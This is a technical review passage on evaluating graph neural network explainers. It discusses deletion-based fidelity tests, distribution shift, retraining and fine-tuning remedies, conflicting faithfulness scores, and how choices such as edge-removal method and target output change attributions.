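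*Measuring What Matters* attributes the low scores of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to their lack of access to the model's internals, which forces them to rely on random perturbations. This explanation can't be right as it stands, since both methods train their masks with gradients that pass through the model. A likelier reason is that pertinence tests a full ranking of edges by deletion, while GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges that is enough to keep the prediction. Its masks also give little information about the order of the edges they keep, and GraphMask's nearly binary gates give even less. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, with a pertinence of 0.90 for node classification.

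GraphMask's score of 0.43 doesn't show that it is worse than random, because ties count as failures. In the earlier four-neighbour example, a perfect ranking deletes the +3 edge first, which changes the class at once. A quarter of the random orders also start with that edge and tie, so the perfect ranking scores only 0.75. A random order used as the explainer's ranking beats another random order at the first deletion only 37.5% of the time. The paper acknowledges this problem in its main text, but its practical guidelines still treat scores below 0.5 as worse than random and recommend rejecting such explanations.

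Random orders are also a weak baseline in node classification. Suppose 4 of the 100 edges in a computation graph touch the node being classified. These edges often matter most, and a random order will usually place many other edges ahead of them. An explainer that put those four first could score well without identifying which of them the model used. A ranking by distance from the node would be a harder baseline to beat.

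The benchmark also leaves out several of the best-known methods, including PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, because of its selection criteria. Every explainer had to handle classification and regression on both nodes and edges, score features as well as edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. The results are good evidence for signed gradients over GNNExplainer and GraphMask in deletion tests on small GCNs and GATs, but they provide no evidence about the excluded methods.

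### When the cut graph is unlike the training graphs

Deletion tests assume that the model's output on a damaged graph is meaningful. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that it often isn't. In MUTAG, the accepted explanation for many molecules is an NO₂ group, which has two bonds, while the average molecule has about 20. Computing Fid− therefore means running a model trained on whole molecules on a two-bond fragment, even though its training didn't determine how it should classify one.

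When deleting edges changes the output, the model may have lost evidence it used, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input. Suppose an explainer picks four bonds that the model doesn't use as evidence but that hold the molecule together. Deleting them leaves several fragments, and the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.55 only because the model was never trained on fragmented molecules. The explainer would get a Fid+ of 0.35 for bonds that carried no evidence.

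Comparing with random deletions helps somewhat because it controls for the number of edges removed, but it doesn't control for their arrangement. Removing four neighbouring bonds changes the graph differently from removing four scattered ones, and explainers differ in how clustered their choices are.

Zheng and colleagues define a good explanation as a small subgraph that contains almost all of the graph's information about the model's label. A trustworthy fidelity score would rank explanations in the same order as this definition, but Zheng and colleagues show that Fid+ and Fid− can fail to do so. The definition is impractical to compute because it requires knowing how likely every possible graph is, so researchers have tried to fix the deletion tests instead.

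### Retraining on cut graphs

If the problem is that the model was never trained on graphs with edges removed, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images in 2019. *GInX-Eval* applies it to graphs by removing the top-ranked edges, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. By this measure, many popular explainers did no better than choosing edges at random, including gradient-based methods, which won the 2026 benchmark.

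These results needn't conflict. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains two chemical groups that indicate mutagenicity, and the original model uses only one of them. Deleting that group changes the model's output, so an explainer that identifies the group scores well in an ordinary deletion test. But a model retrained without the group can learn to use the other one and be just as accurate, so the same explainer gets no credit in a test that retrains the model.

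Rezaei and colleagues run an explainer on every training graph and make two reduced versions of each, one with only the highest-ranked share of edges, such as the top 30%, and one with only the lowest-ranked share. They train a fresh network on each set of reduced graphs and test it on complete ones. If the network does well after training on only the top edges, those edges contained enough evidence to predict the label. If it also does well after training on only the bottom edges, the explainer missed some of the evidence. A good explainer should therefore give high accuracy with its top 30% and low accuracy with the other 70%.

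They test on uncut graphs because the way a graph is cut can reveal its label. If an explainer always leaves a star shape in one class and a chain in the other, a network can learn to tell stars from chains. It would then score perfectly on test graphs cut in the same way, even if neither shape was relevant to the original task.

Nodes that lose all their edges cause another problem, because their features remain in the graph. On MUTAG, networks trained with all the atoms but only a few bonds still reached 65% accuracy. When Rezaei and colleagues removed the isolated atoms, accuracy fell to 17%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. This suggests that the networks learned patterns from the fragments that led to wrong predictions on whole molecules. Testing on complete graphs thus brings back the mismatch that retraining was meant to remove, except that the networks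 are now trained on fragments and tested on whole graphs.

Rezaei and colleagues deal with this by drawing conclusions only from high accuracy, which shows that the remaining edges were predictive. Low accuracy shows very little, because it could come from missing evidence, the mismatch or a bad training run. This rule is sensible, but it makes it hard to prove that an explainer is bad.

Their results varied widely between settings. GNNExplainer was close to random in most of them. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer found both the house and the cycle for a GCN but missed one of them for a GIN, while Grad-CAM found both for the GIN but not for the GCN. On BA-3Motifs, which adds a third class with triangles, PGExplainer did no better than random for the GCN. The ranking of methods also changed with the share of edges kept, and SubgraphX's results jumped because its subgraph at 30% isn't necessarily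 contained in its subgraph at 50% or 70%. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark, and recommend it only for comparing methods on a specific network, dataset and share of edges.

The more basic problem is that a retrained model is not the model the explanations describe. It has different weights and may use different evidence. Suppose a model recognises houses by their triangular roofs, but an explainer wrongly returns the square below. A new network trained on those squares can learn to recognise houses by them, and will then classify complete graphs correctly because every house contains a square. The explainer gets a perfect score even though the original model does not recognise houses by the square.

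In a similar case, Rezaei and colleagues trained a new GIN and a GCN on the edges that Grad-CAM had selected for a GIN. With 30% of the edges, the GCN was clearly more accurate than the new GIN, even though the edges had been chosen to explain a GIN. The score therefore depends on what the new network can learn from the edges, regardless of how the original network used them. Retraining is a reasonable way to test which edges predict the label, but it can't by itself show which edges an existing model used. Zheng and colleagues also point out that evaluators often have to treat that model as a black box they can't retrain.

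### Removing only a random part

Zheng and colleagues leave the model unchanged and do less damage to the graph. Instead of deleting the whole explanation, their robust version of Fid+ deletes each of its edges with some probability $\alpha$ and averages over many random draws:

$$\text{RFid}^+ = f_c(G) - \mathbb{E}_S\big[f_c(G\setminus S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the random set of deleted edges. RFid− does the same with the edges outside the explanation. For a molecule with 20 bonds and a two-bond explanation, Fid− leaves two bonds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, RFid− leaves about 18, so the model sees something much closer to a normal molecule. On synthetic and real datasets, Zheng and colleagues found that the robust scores agreed better with known explanations than the standard ones did.

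This method still tests the original model, which is a major advantage over retraining. However, it adds a setting, $\alpha$, and requires many runs of the model for each explanation. A small $\alpha$ keeps the graph realistic but makes it unlikely that several edges disappear together. Suppose either of two bonds is enough for a prediction, and the probability falls by 0.60 only when both are gone. With $\alpha = 0.3$, both disappear in 9% of draws, so RFid+ is about 0.05. If the prediction instead requires both bonds, the probability falls when at least one is gone, which happens in 51% of draws, so RFid+ is about 0.31. Fid+ is 0.60 in both cases. Explainers therefore get a lower robust score when the evidence they find is redundant, even if they have found all of it.

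Removing only some of the edges also reduces the distribution shift but doesn't eliminate it, because deleting even a single bond can open a ring and produce a molecule unlike any in the training data.

### Fine-tuning on random cuts

*F-Fidelity* (2024) both changes the model and limits how much of the input is removed. It continues training a copy of the trained model on inputs with randomly hidden parts, then computes fidelity on that copy. Because the hidden parts don't depend on any explainer, their shape can't reveal the label, as stars and chains could in ordinary retraining. The same copy is used for every explainer, which makes the comparison fairer and requires much less computation than training a network for each.

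In experiments on several kinds of data, *F-Fidelity* measured the quality of explanations better than earlier scores did. Under certain conditions, its results also indicated the size of the true explanation. The paper leaves fine-tuning with little training data for future work. This could be an obstacle for a dataset such as MUTAG, which has 188 molecules in the version that Rezaei and colleagues used.

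Fine-tuning changes the model less than training from scratch, but it may still change which edges the model uses. A model that uses only the roof of a house may learn to use the square as well, because the roof is often partly hidden during fine-tuning. An explainer that correctly described the original model could then score lower because the fine-tuned copy no longer depends on the roof alone. Checking that the copy makes the same predictions on intact graphs wouldn't rule this out, since both versions can label every house correctly.

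### Scoring by generalization to shifted data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn the shift into the test. Their idea is that a model guided towards the true causes of a label should cope better with unfamiliar graphs. They run an explainer on a trained model, find the connected pattern that it marks most often, and label every node in a match as important. They then train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at all the other nodes, so that it learns to ignore them. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage change in accuracy on shifted data compared with an unguided GNN:

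$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unguided}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{unguided}}}\times 100\%$$

The study creates the shifts by dividing each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, then training on one part and testing on the others. It covered two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers, and required 11,200 trained models, a very large number for an evaluation method.

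In the main results, guidance from the known answers improved GATs by 0.01% to 10.58%. A GIN did worse with guidance on two parts of one molecular dataset. On MUTAG, most explainers helped, but less than the known answers did. Input×Gradient, which *Measuring What Matters* recommends as the default for most tasks, reduced accuracy on two of MUTAG's four parts.

On the synthetic TRIANGLE dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero, which reflects the pattern-matching step more than the explainers themselves. The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty applied to nothing and the guided model was the same as the unguided one.

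The positive scores are also less impressive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result from the three remaining parts of the data. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the best one would be positive seven times out of eight.

EGS can also give a faithful explainer a low score. If the first model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explainer will mark the shortcut, the new model will learn it, and performance on shifted data will suffer. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want explanations to identify real causes, for example in drug discovery. For someone who wants to know what an existing model did, EGS has the same weakness as an answer key and takes much more computation. Because it scores nodes, it also can't show which of a node's edges mattered.

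### Faithfulness scores that disagree with each other

Even without distribution shift, people who use deletion tests have to choose among many versions of them. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that these versions aren't interchangeable. They start from two strict definitions. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the model's output. It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. Real scores relax these definitions by averaging over a limited set of changes:

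$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big] \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

Here $p_R$ produces altered graphs that keep the explanation $R$ intact, $p_C$ produces altered graphs that keep everything outside $R$ intact, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In this raw form, a good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. The common sufficiency scores differ in both $p_R$ and $d$.

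| Score | Change to everything outside the explanation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Sets the features to zero | Difference across all class probabilities |
| Fid− | Deletes all edges and sets the features to zero | Change in the predicted class's probability |
| RFid− | Deletes a random subset of edges | Change in the predicted class's probability |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiplies by the explainer's own scores | Whether the predicted class stays the same |

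An explanation can be perfect by one of these scores and as bad as possible by another. The proof is short. Suppose at least one altered graph contains the whole explanation but gets a completely different prediction. A score that never tries this graph may find nothing wrong, while a score that tries only this graph gives the worst possible result. The measure $d$ can matter as much. If an alteration changes three class probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the predicted class's probability hasn't moved at all, although the model's view of the other two classes has reversed. (What it means to "remove" an edge is a further choice, which the next section takes up.)

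Azzolin and colleagues also looked for reversals in practice. They compared explanations from LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select their own subgraphs, on a dataset of planted motifs. One version of the sufficiency score replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph and deleted random edges, while the other only deleted random edges. The results below are on a scale where 100 is best.

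| Model | Familiar graphs, swap and delete | Familiar graphs, delete only | Shifted graphs, swap and delete | Shifted graphs, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

On familiar graphs, LECI's explanations beat GSAT's under the first version and lose to them under the second. The gaps are only two or three points, with standard deviations of one to three points over five training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence. A much larger change appears under the swap-and-delete version, where CIGA moves from last on familiar graphs to first on shifted ones. Under the delete-only version, it moves from last to second. On a dataset of coloured digits, the three models kept the same order in all four conditions. The proof shows that the scores can disagree completely, and the experiments suggest that they sometimes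 disagree enough to change a ranking. These experiments compare three models that each explain themselves, so they don't show how often the scores would reorder several explainers applied to one model.

A more specific defect of the necessity scores is that padding an explanation with useless edges doesn't lower them. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, so extra edges that don't affect the model's output make no difference. RFid+ deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge doesn't depend on how many others there are. With five relevant edges and a deletion probability of 0.3, that chance is 83%, whether the explanation has five edges or fifty.

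Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead, set as a share of the average graph size in the dataset. If an explanation contains only the five relevant edges, deleting two edges always removes a relevant one. If it also contains 15 irrelevant edges, the chance of removing a relevant one falls to 45%. In a test on GSAT's explanations, RFid+ rose from 18 to 21 when the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. Comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, as Yuan and colleagues recommended in their survey, avoids much of this problem without a new score.

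Azzolin and colleagues warn that, because faithfulness scores depend so much on these settings, a bank could choose the ones that make its explanations of loan decisions look faithful and not disclose them. Readers can't interpret a faithfulness score unless they know how the graph was altered and which measure was used.

Choosing the strictest version doesn't solve the problem, at least for networks designed to distinguish as many graphs as possible. GINs use sums to try to make the network injective, so that any change to the part of the graph the model reads changes the output at least slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation for an injective GNN is the entire graph in graph classification, or everything within reach of the model's layers in node classification. That explanation is the same whatever the model has learned. A useful explanation therefore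 has to ignore output changes below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

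## The view that the methods answer different questions

If a faithfulness score depends on how someone altered the graph, an edge's attribution may depend on a similar choice inside the explainer. Some researchers conclude that much of the disagreement between explainers comes from different definitions of importance. They argue that each method measures something definite, so two different rankings of the same edges can both be right.

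### Two correct rankings of one node

When we explained the probability for the four-neighbour node, the gradient ranked the −2 edge second and occlusion ranked the +1 edge second. Weakening the −2 edge by 1% changes the probability by 0.0021, and weakening the +1 edge by 1% changes it by 0.0011. Deleting the −2 edge changes it by 0.10, and deleting the +1 edge changes it by 0.15. The two rankings don't conflict, because the gradient's is correct for small changes and occlusion's is correct for deletions.

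Sarpong and Commey argue for a strict version of this view, in which a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of an absent feature, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. They point out that commonly reported disagreements, such as the one between plain gradients and KernelSHAP, don't meet this condition because the two methods compute different quantities.

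Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave the view a mathematical basis. They proved that eight popular methods, none of them specific to graphs, all fit a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood from which the changes come, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$.

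| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | The network's slope |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | The network's slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | The network's slope |
| Occlusion | Switching single features | The network's output |
| KernelSHAP | Removing random sets of features | The network's output |

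Han and colleagues then proved a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the network and the closest linear model. For example, judging by the gradient, deleting the +3 edge should lower the probability by 0.31, but the actual drop is 0.61. If the network is linear, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. This is why all four methods gave 3, 1, −2 and 0 when we explained the logit.

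The theorem rules out a universally best explanation, but it doesn't show how often the neighbourhoods people care about need different explanations. Its proof takes an input on which the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it, which may be one that nobody cares about.

Some explainers' goals differ more obviously. *RACE* (2026), which introduces a counterfactual explainer, notes that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for edges that preserve a prediction and therefore can't answer counterfactual queries. In the molecule with two copies of a harmful group, keeping either copy preserves the prediction, but changing the prediction requires deleting both.

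### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

If a disagreement comes from definitions, we should be able to predict one explainer's output from another's. He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang did this for GNNExplainer and edge gradients. Their proofs assume a GNN that sums its messages, has no constant terms and sorts nodes into two classes, with $\sigma(z)$ as the probability of the predicted class.

For a network with one linear layer, they prove that GNNExplainer's original objective, without the penalties, is optimized by keeping exactly the edges with positive gradients. The logit in such a network is a sum of contributions, so keeping an edge with a positive contribution always raises the model's confidence, while keeping one with a negative contribution lowers it.

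For deeper networks, the result needs a condition. Let $\omega^*_{ij}$ be the best weight for an edge when the other edges' weights stay fixed. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_{ij}} > 0 \ \text{ for all } \omega_{ij}\in[0,1] \ \Rightarrow\ \omega^*_{ij}=1, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_{ij}} < 0 \ \text{ for all } \omega_{ij}\in[0,1] \ \Rightarrow\ \omega^*_{ij}=0$$

If every increase in the weight raises the logit, the highest weight is best, however small the increases are. The mask therefore depends on the sign of the gradient and not on its size, which is why the four-neighbour node got a mask of 1, 1, 0, 0.

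The size penalty adds a constant $\alpha$ to the slope of the loss, so the condition has to hold for their sum. If the sum keeps the same sign throughout, the entropy term only speeds up the weight's move towards 0 or 1. If the sign changes along the way, as it did for the +1 edge with a size penalty of 0.05, the entropy term can keep the weight at the wrong end.

To test the theory, He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with Positive Gradients, a mask that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They used a one-layer linear network on the negative-evidence task, with 10 red, 10 blue and 1,980 grey nodes. The average cosine similarity was 0.998. This comes close to directly confirming the theory, since the network met its assumptions and they ran GNNExplainer to convergence.

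The evidence from deeper networks is less conclusive. The similarity was 0.847 for a four-layer network on the infection task, but GNNExplainer's training was short there, so many mask weights may have stayed near 0.5. A mask with equal weights on every edge has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{p}$ with a mask that keeps a share $p$ of the edges, so its similarity would be 0.85 if 72% of the edges had positive gradients. He and colleagues include a mask of all the edges among their baselines, and 0.847 means little without that comparison. They also report a similarity of 0.957 for a two-layer GCN on Cora, but only for one illustrative node.

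The theory also explains why running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target recovers the negative evidence. When He and colleagues subtracted these reversed masks from the original ones, the result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients on the negative-evidence task. In this case, the two methods disagreed almost entirely because GNNExplainer leaves out negative evidence.

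With three colours, GNNExplainer still matched Positive Gradients, but the raw gradients no longer gave negative scores to edges from neighbours of other colours. The network could learn the evidence for each class separately, so an edge from a blue neighbour might raise the logit for blue without lowering the logit for red.

The theory is weakest for graph classification. There, unlike in node classification, almost all gradients change sign as an edge's weight falls from 1 to 0, so the condition for deeper networks almost never holds. GNNExplainer still resembled Positive Gradients in tests by He and colleagues. They suggest that its penalties push it to discard edges whose gradients are negative at full weight, but they didn't test this separately. Their graph classifiers also used layer normalization, which rescales the states inside the network. That may have caused some of the sign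 changes, so the difference from node classification isn't necessarily due to the task.

### Gradients and occlusion, layer by layer

He and colleagues also proved that edge gradients and occlusion give the same scores in a linear GNN if each layer has its own copy of every edge. Suppose P's information travels to Q and back in a linear two-layer network and adds 5 to P's logit. The information crosses the citation P–Q twice, so if both layers share a single weight $\omega$ for that citation, the contribution is $5\omega^2$. The gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 10, but deleting the citation removes only 5. With a separate weight in each layer, the contribution is $5\,\omega^{(1)}\omega^{(2)}$, and both methods give each copy a score of 5.

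This is because a path through the network uses only one edge per layer, so the logit depends linearly on each copy's weight. The scores in one layer therefore also add up to the logit, and deleting several edges from that layer changes the logit by exactly the sum of their scores.

To extend this to ReLU networks, He and colleagues assume that every ReLU unit is on with the same probability, independently of the others. The network then behaves like a linear one on average. This is a strong assumption, because units that respond to the same neighbour probably switch on together. What holds on average also may not hold for a single prediction. Even so, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in all four layers of the infection network.

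He and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes. It also treats edges one at a time, so it may miss dependencies that arise when GNNExplainer adjusts all the weights together. They leave explainers that train a separate network, such as PGExplainer, for future work.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues found a more basic source of disagreement in the phrase "removing an edge", which has at least two meanings. Suppose a node averages three messages, 3, 3 and 6, to get 4, and we remove the two edges that carry the 3s. Structural deletion takes those edges out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on them. The node now has one neighbour, so its average is 6. Message suppression sets the two messages to zero and leaves the rest of the computation alone. The node still divides by three, so it gets 6/3 = 2.

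If the logit equals this average, removing the same two edges raises it by 2 under structural deletion, so they count against the class, but lowers it by 2 under message suppression, so they count for it. Both results are accurate, because the average would have been higher without those two neighbours, even though their messages supplied 2 of the 4.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output if the final prediction depends only on the node states and every layer meets two conditions. Adding a message of zero must not change the combined message, and the weight on each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist.

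A GIN meets both conditions because it adds its messages, each with a weight of 1. A GCN's weights depend on how many edges a node has, and GATv2's weights must sum to one over the neighbours, so both fail the condition on weights. A plain average fails the condition on zeros because a zero message still counts towards the number the node divides by. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the two failures can cancel out in contrived layers.

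When a layer adds up weighted messages, the gap between the interventions in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\to v\ \text{remaining}}\big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,\psi(x_u)$$

where $c_{uv}$ is a message's weight in the intact graph, $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after structural deletion, and $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$. The removed messages don't appear in the formula, so the whole gap comes from the ones that remain. We can write the averaging example this way by giving each message a weight of 1/3. Structural deletion raises the last message's weight to 1, so the gap is $(1-\tfrac13)\times 6 = 4$, the difference between 6 and 2. Large changes in the weights don't guarantee a large gap, because changes to positive and negative messages can cancel.

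On a small graph with untrained networks, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removals. The largest difference in the logit was 0.605 for a GCN, 0.715 for GATv2 and zero for a GIN. For GraphSAGE, which can add or average its messages, it was zero when adding and 0.410 when averaging.

Explainers that perturb the model have to make the same choice. Occlusion deletes the edge from the graph, but a common implementation of GNNExplainer multiplies each message by its mask weight after the layer has computed the degrees. GraphMask replaces a message with a learned vector instead of zero. If that replacement were 4, the averaging node would get a third answer, 4.67.

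*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) chooses message suppression, keeping the degrees of the unmasked graph so that a mask of all ones reproduces the original output exactly. But this isn't a reason to prefer suppression, because degrees computed from the mask weights would also equal their original values when every weight is 1.

### Testing each ranking under both interventions

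To see whether the choice matters in trained models, Di Mauro and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients in two ways. For the structural ranking, each arc's weight enters the calculation before the layer computes degrees or attention. For the message ranking, it multiplies the finished message. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of arcs in each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression, and measured how far the output fell:

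$$F_{OP} = \int_0^{0.5}\Big[\Phi(G) - \Phi\big(T_P(G, U_q(r_O))\big)\Big]\,dq$$

$\Phi$ is the output, usually the logit of the predicted class. $U_q(r_O)$ is the top share $q$ of arcs in ranking $r_O$, and $T_P$ is the way of removing them. $O$ and $P$ can each be $S$ for structural or $M$ for message. Comparing the four areas gives

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

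$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. If both are positive, each ranking does best under its own intervention. The interaction $D$ can be positive even when one ranking leads under both interventions, provided that its lead is larger under its own.

The study covered nine graph-classification datasets, with networks of two to five layers and ten training runs at each depth. The nine GINs were a control, and the two interventions agreed on them to within 0.00001 on the logit. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded a dataset on which the models had learned almost nothing, which left 11 combinations of dataset and network, or cells, with a GCN or GATv2. The table shows five of them.

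| Cell | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 cells, and in those 10 it was positive for all ten training seeds. In nine cells, each ranking did best under its own intervention. Some of the leads were large. Under structural deletion on Mutagenicity, the structural ranking lowered the GCN's logit by an average of about 1.8 more than the message ranking did (the area divided by 0.5, the range of $q$).

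A ranking usually does best in the test that resembles the method used to produce it. A benchmark that uses only structural deletion therefore favors explainers that also use structural deletion, and a reader might mistake this advantage for a more accurate explanation of the model.

The pattern was much less clear for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues trained one mask for each intervention, and each mask did best under its own intervention in only four of the 11 cells. When they kept one GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only how they removed the arcs, its score changed detectably in seven cells. Under message suppression, it rose in five and fell in two. They call these results exploratory, partly because GNNExplainer often ranked the arcs differently when they restarted it.

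They also list several limits on the main results. The datasets aren't a random sample, so the result of 10 out of 11 can't be used to estimate how common the effect is elsewhere. Only three cells use GATv2, and all three use molecular data. Both interventions can put the model in an unfamiliar state, since structural deletion can create impossible molecules and message suppression can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training. A large area shows only that the output is sensitive to the chosen intervention.

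### Which output to explain

The question also depends on which output is being explained. Suppose a model's logits for two classes are 3 and 1, and one edge adds 1 to both. Deleting the edge lowers the logits to 2 and 0, but the predicted class's probability stays at 0.88 because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. An explainer applied to the predicted class's logit therefore gives the edge a score of 1, while one applied to its probability gives it 0.

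Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability. They therefore recommend scoring deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy.

Probabilities have the opposite problem. They barely move when the model is already confident, which is why occlusion gave the −2 edge such a small score. An alternative that Di Mauro and colleagues also tested is the margin between the predicted class and the rest:

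$$\text{margin} = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k}$$

With two classes, the margin is the difference between the logits, which is 2 in the example with or without the edge. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the margin, and it doesn't flatten out as the model becomes more certain. It is probably the best default for questions about support for a class.

In the crossed study, the interaction was positive in 10 cells on the logit, nine on the margin and 10 on the probability, though not always the same cells. For the GCN on SPMotif, another dataset with planted motifs, the interaction was 0.497 on the logit but only 0.015 on the margin, so most of the effect on the logit seems to have been a shift that the other classes' logits shared. The GCN on BA-2Motifs had no clear interaction on the logit but a positive one on the probability.

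The choice of output measure can also affect which explainer looks better. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX by deleting equal numbers of arcs. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, deleting GNNExplainer's arcs changed the predicted class 7.2 percentage points more often than deleting SubgraphX's, but they found no clear difference between the explainers on the logit or the margin.

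### Which class and which unit

An explainer also needs a target class. *torch_geometric.explain*, the explanation module of the popular GNN library PyTorch Geometric, lets the user explain either "the model" or "the phenomenon". The first setting uses the class the model predicted, and the second uses a label the user supplies, normally the true one. The two are the same when the prediction is correct. If the model classifies a non-mutagenic molecule as mutagenic, the explainer looks for bonds that support "mutagenic" under the first setting and "not mutagenic" under the second, so the results should differ.

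The unit matters because removing one arc of a bond leaves the other in place. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the scores of each bond's two arcs and removed both together, each ranking did best under its own intervention in all 11 cells, up from nine. The interaction for the GCN on BA-2Motifs went from −0.26, which was not clearly different from zero, to 0.33. In DIG, another software library, GNNExplainer has an option to give both arcs of an edge the same weight. It is off by default, so two people who run GNNExplainer on the same molecule can rank its bonds differently if only one of them turns it on.

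In some graphs, such as payment networks, an edge from A to B means something different from an edge from B to A, and a single score for both would lose that difference. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested what happens when researchers make a directed graph undirected before training. They built artificial graphs in which one-way edges join two communities, and measured how well explainers found the planted answer. GNNExplainer's AUROC was 0.793 on the undirected version and 0.914 when they kept the directions. On the undirected benchmark BA-Shapes, the two procedures gave nearly the same result. However, each procedure also trained a different model, so the gap may partly reflect the model trained with directions learning the intended rule better.

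Edges can also have types, such as "wrote" and "cites" in a graph of authors and papers. *RACE* scores whole edge types and argues that earlier counterfactual explainers can't do this because the graphs they work on no longer include the types.

### Disagreements that definitions don't explain

People can use this view to excuse any disagreement between methods by saying, after the fact, that the methods answered different questions. To guard against this, we can state the question first and then check whether a method built for that question answers it well.

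Some methods fail this check in the crossed study. On Synth-Dist and BA-2Motifs, the structural ranking for the GCN did worse than the message ranking even under structural deletion, the intervention for which Di Mauro and colleagues had designed the structural ranking. This may be because Integrated Gradients fades out all the arcs together, while the test removes the top ones completely and leaves the others at full strength. A method can therefore match a question only partly, even when both define removal in the same way.

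Noise also causes disagreement, separately from differences in definition. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for telling the two causes apart. The first is to check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. The second is to compare their baselines and what each treats as an absent feature. The third is to rerun each method with a larger computing budget to see how much of its score is approximation error. The last is to report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ.

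The third step can take a lot of computation. Di Mauro and colleagues increased the number of steps in Integrated Gradients until the scores added up to within 5% of the right total, which took 100 to 6,400 steps depending on the model. Anyone who compares methods using a fixed 50 steps for every model could easily mistake approximation error for disagreement. Di Mauro and colleagues also point out that a correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right.

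Other methods may not answer any question about the model. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones. If an explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. In the original experiments on image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution failed this test. Han and colleagues also found that neither method fits their account of explanations as local approximations.

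Yet both methods did well in the deletion tests of *Measuring What Matters*, probably in part because its networks have only two layers. The methods differ from ordinary gradients only in how they treat ReLUs, so they have few chances to differ in a network that shallow. Sarpong and Commey caution that the results of such tests depend on the network and the data. The failures on images therefore don't prove that the methods fail on every GNN, but anyone who wants to use them on a deeper GNN should run the test first.

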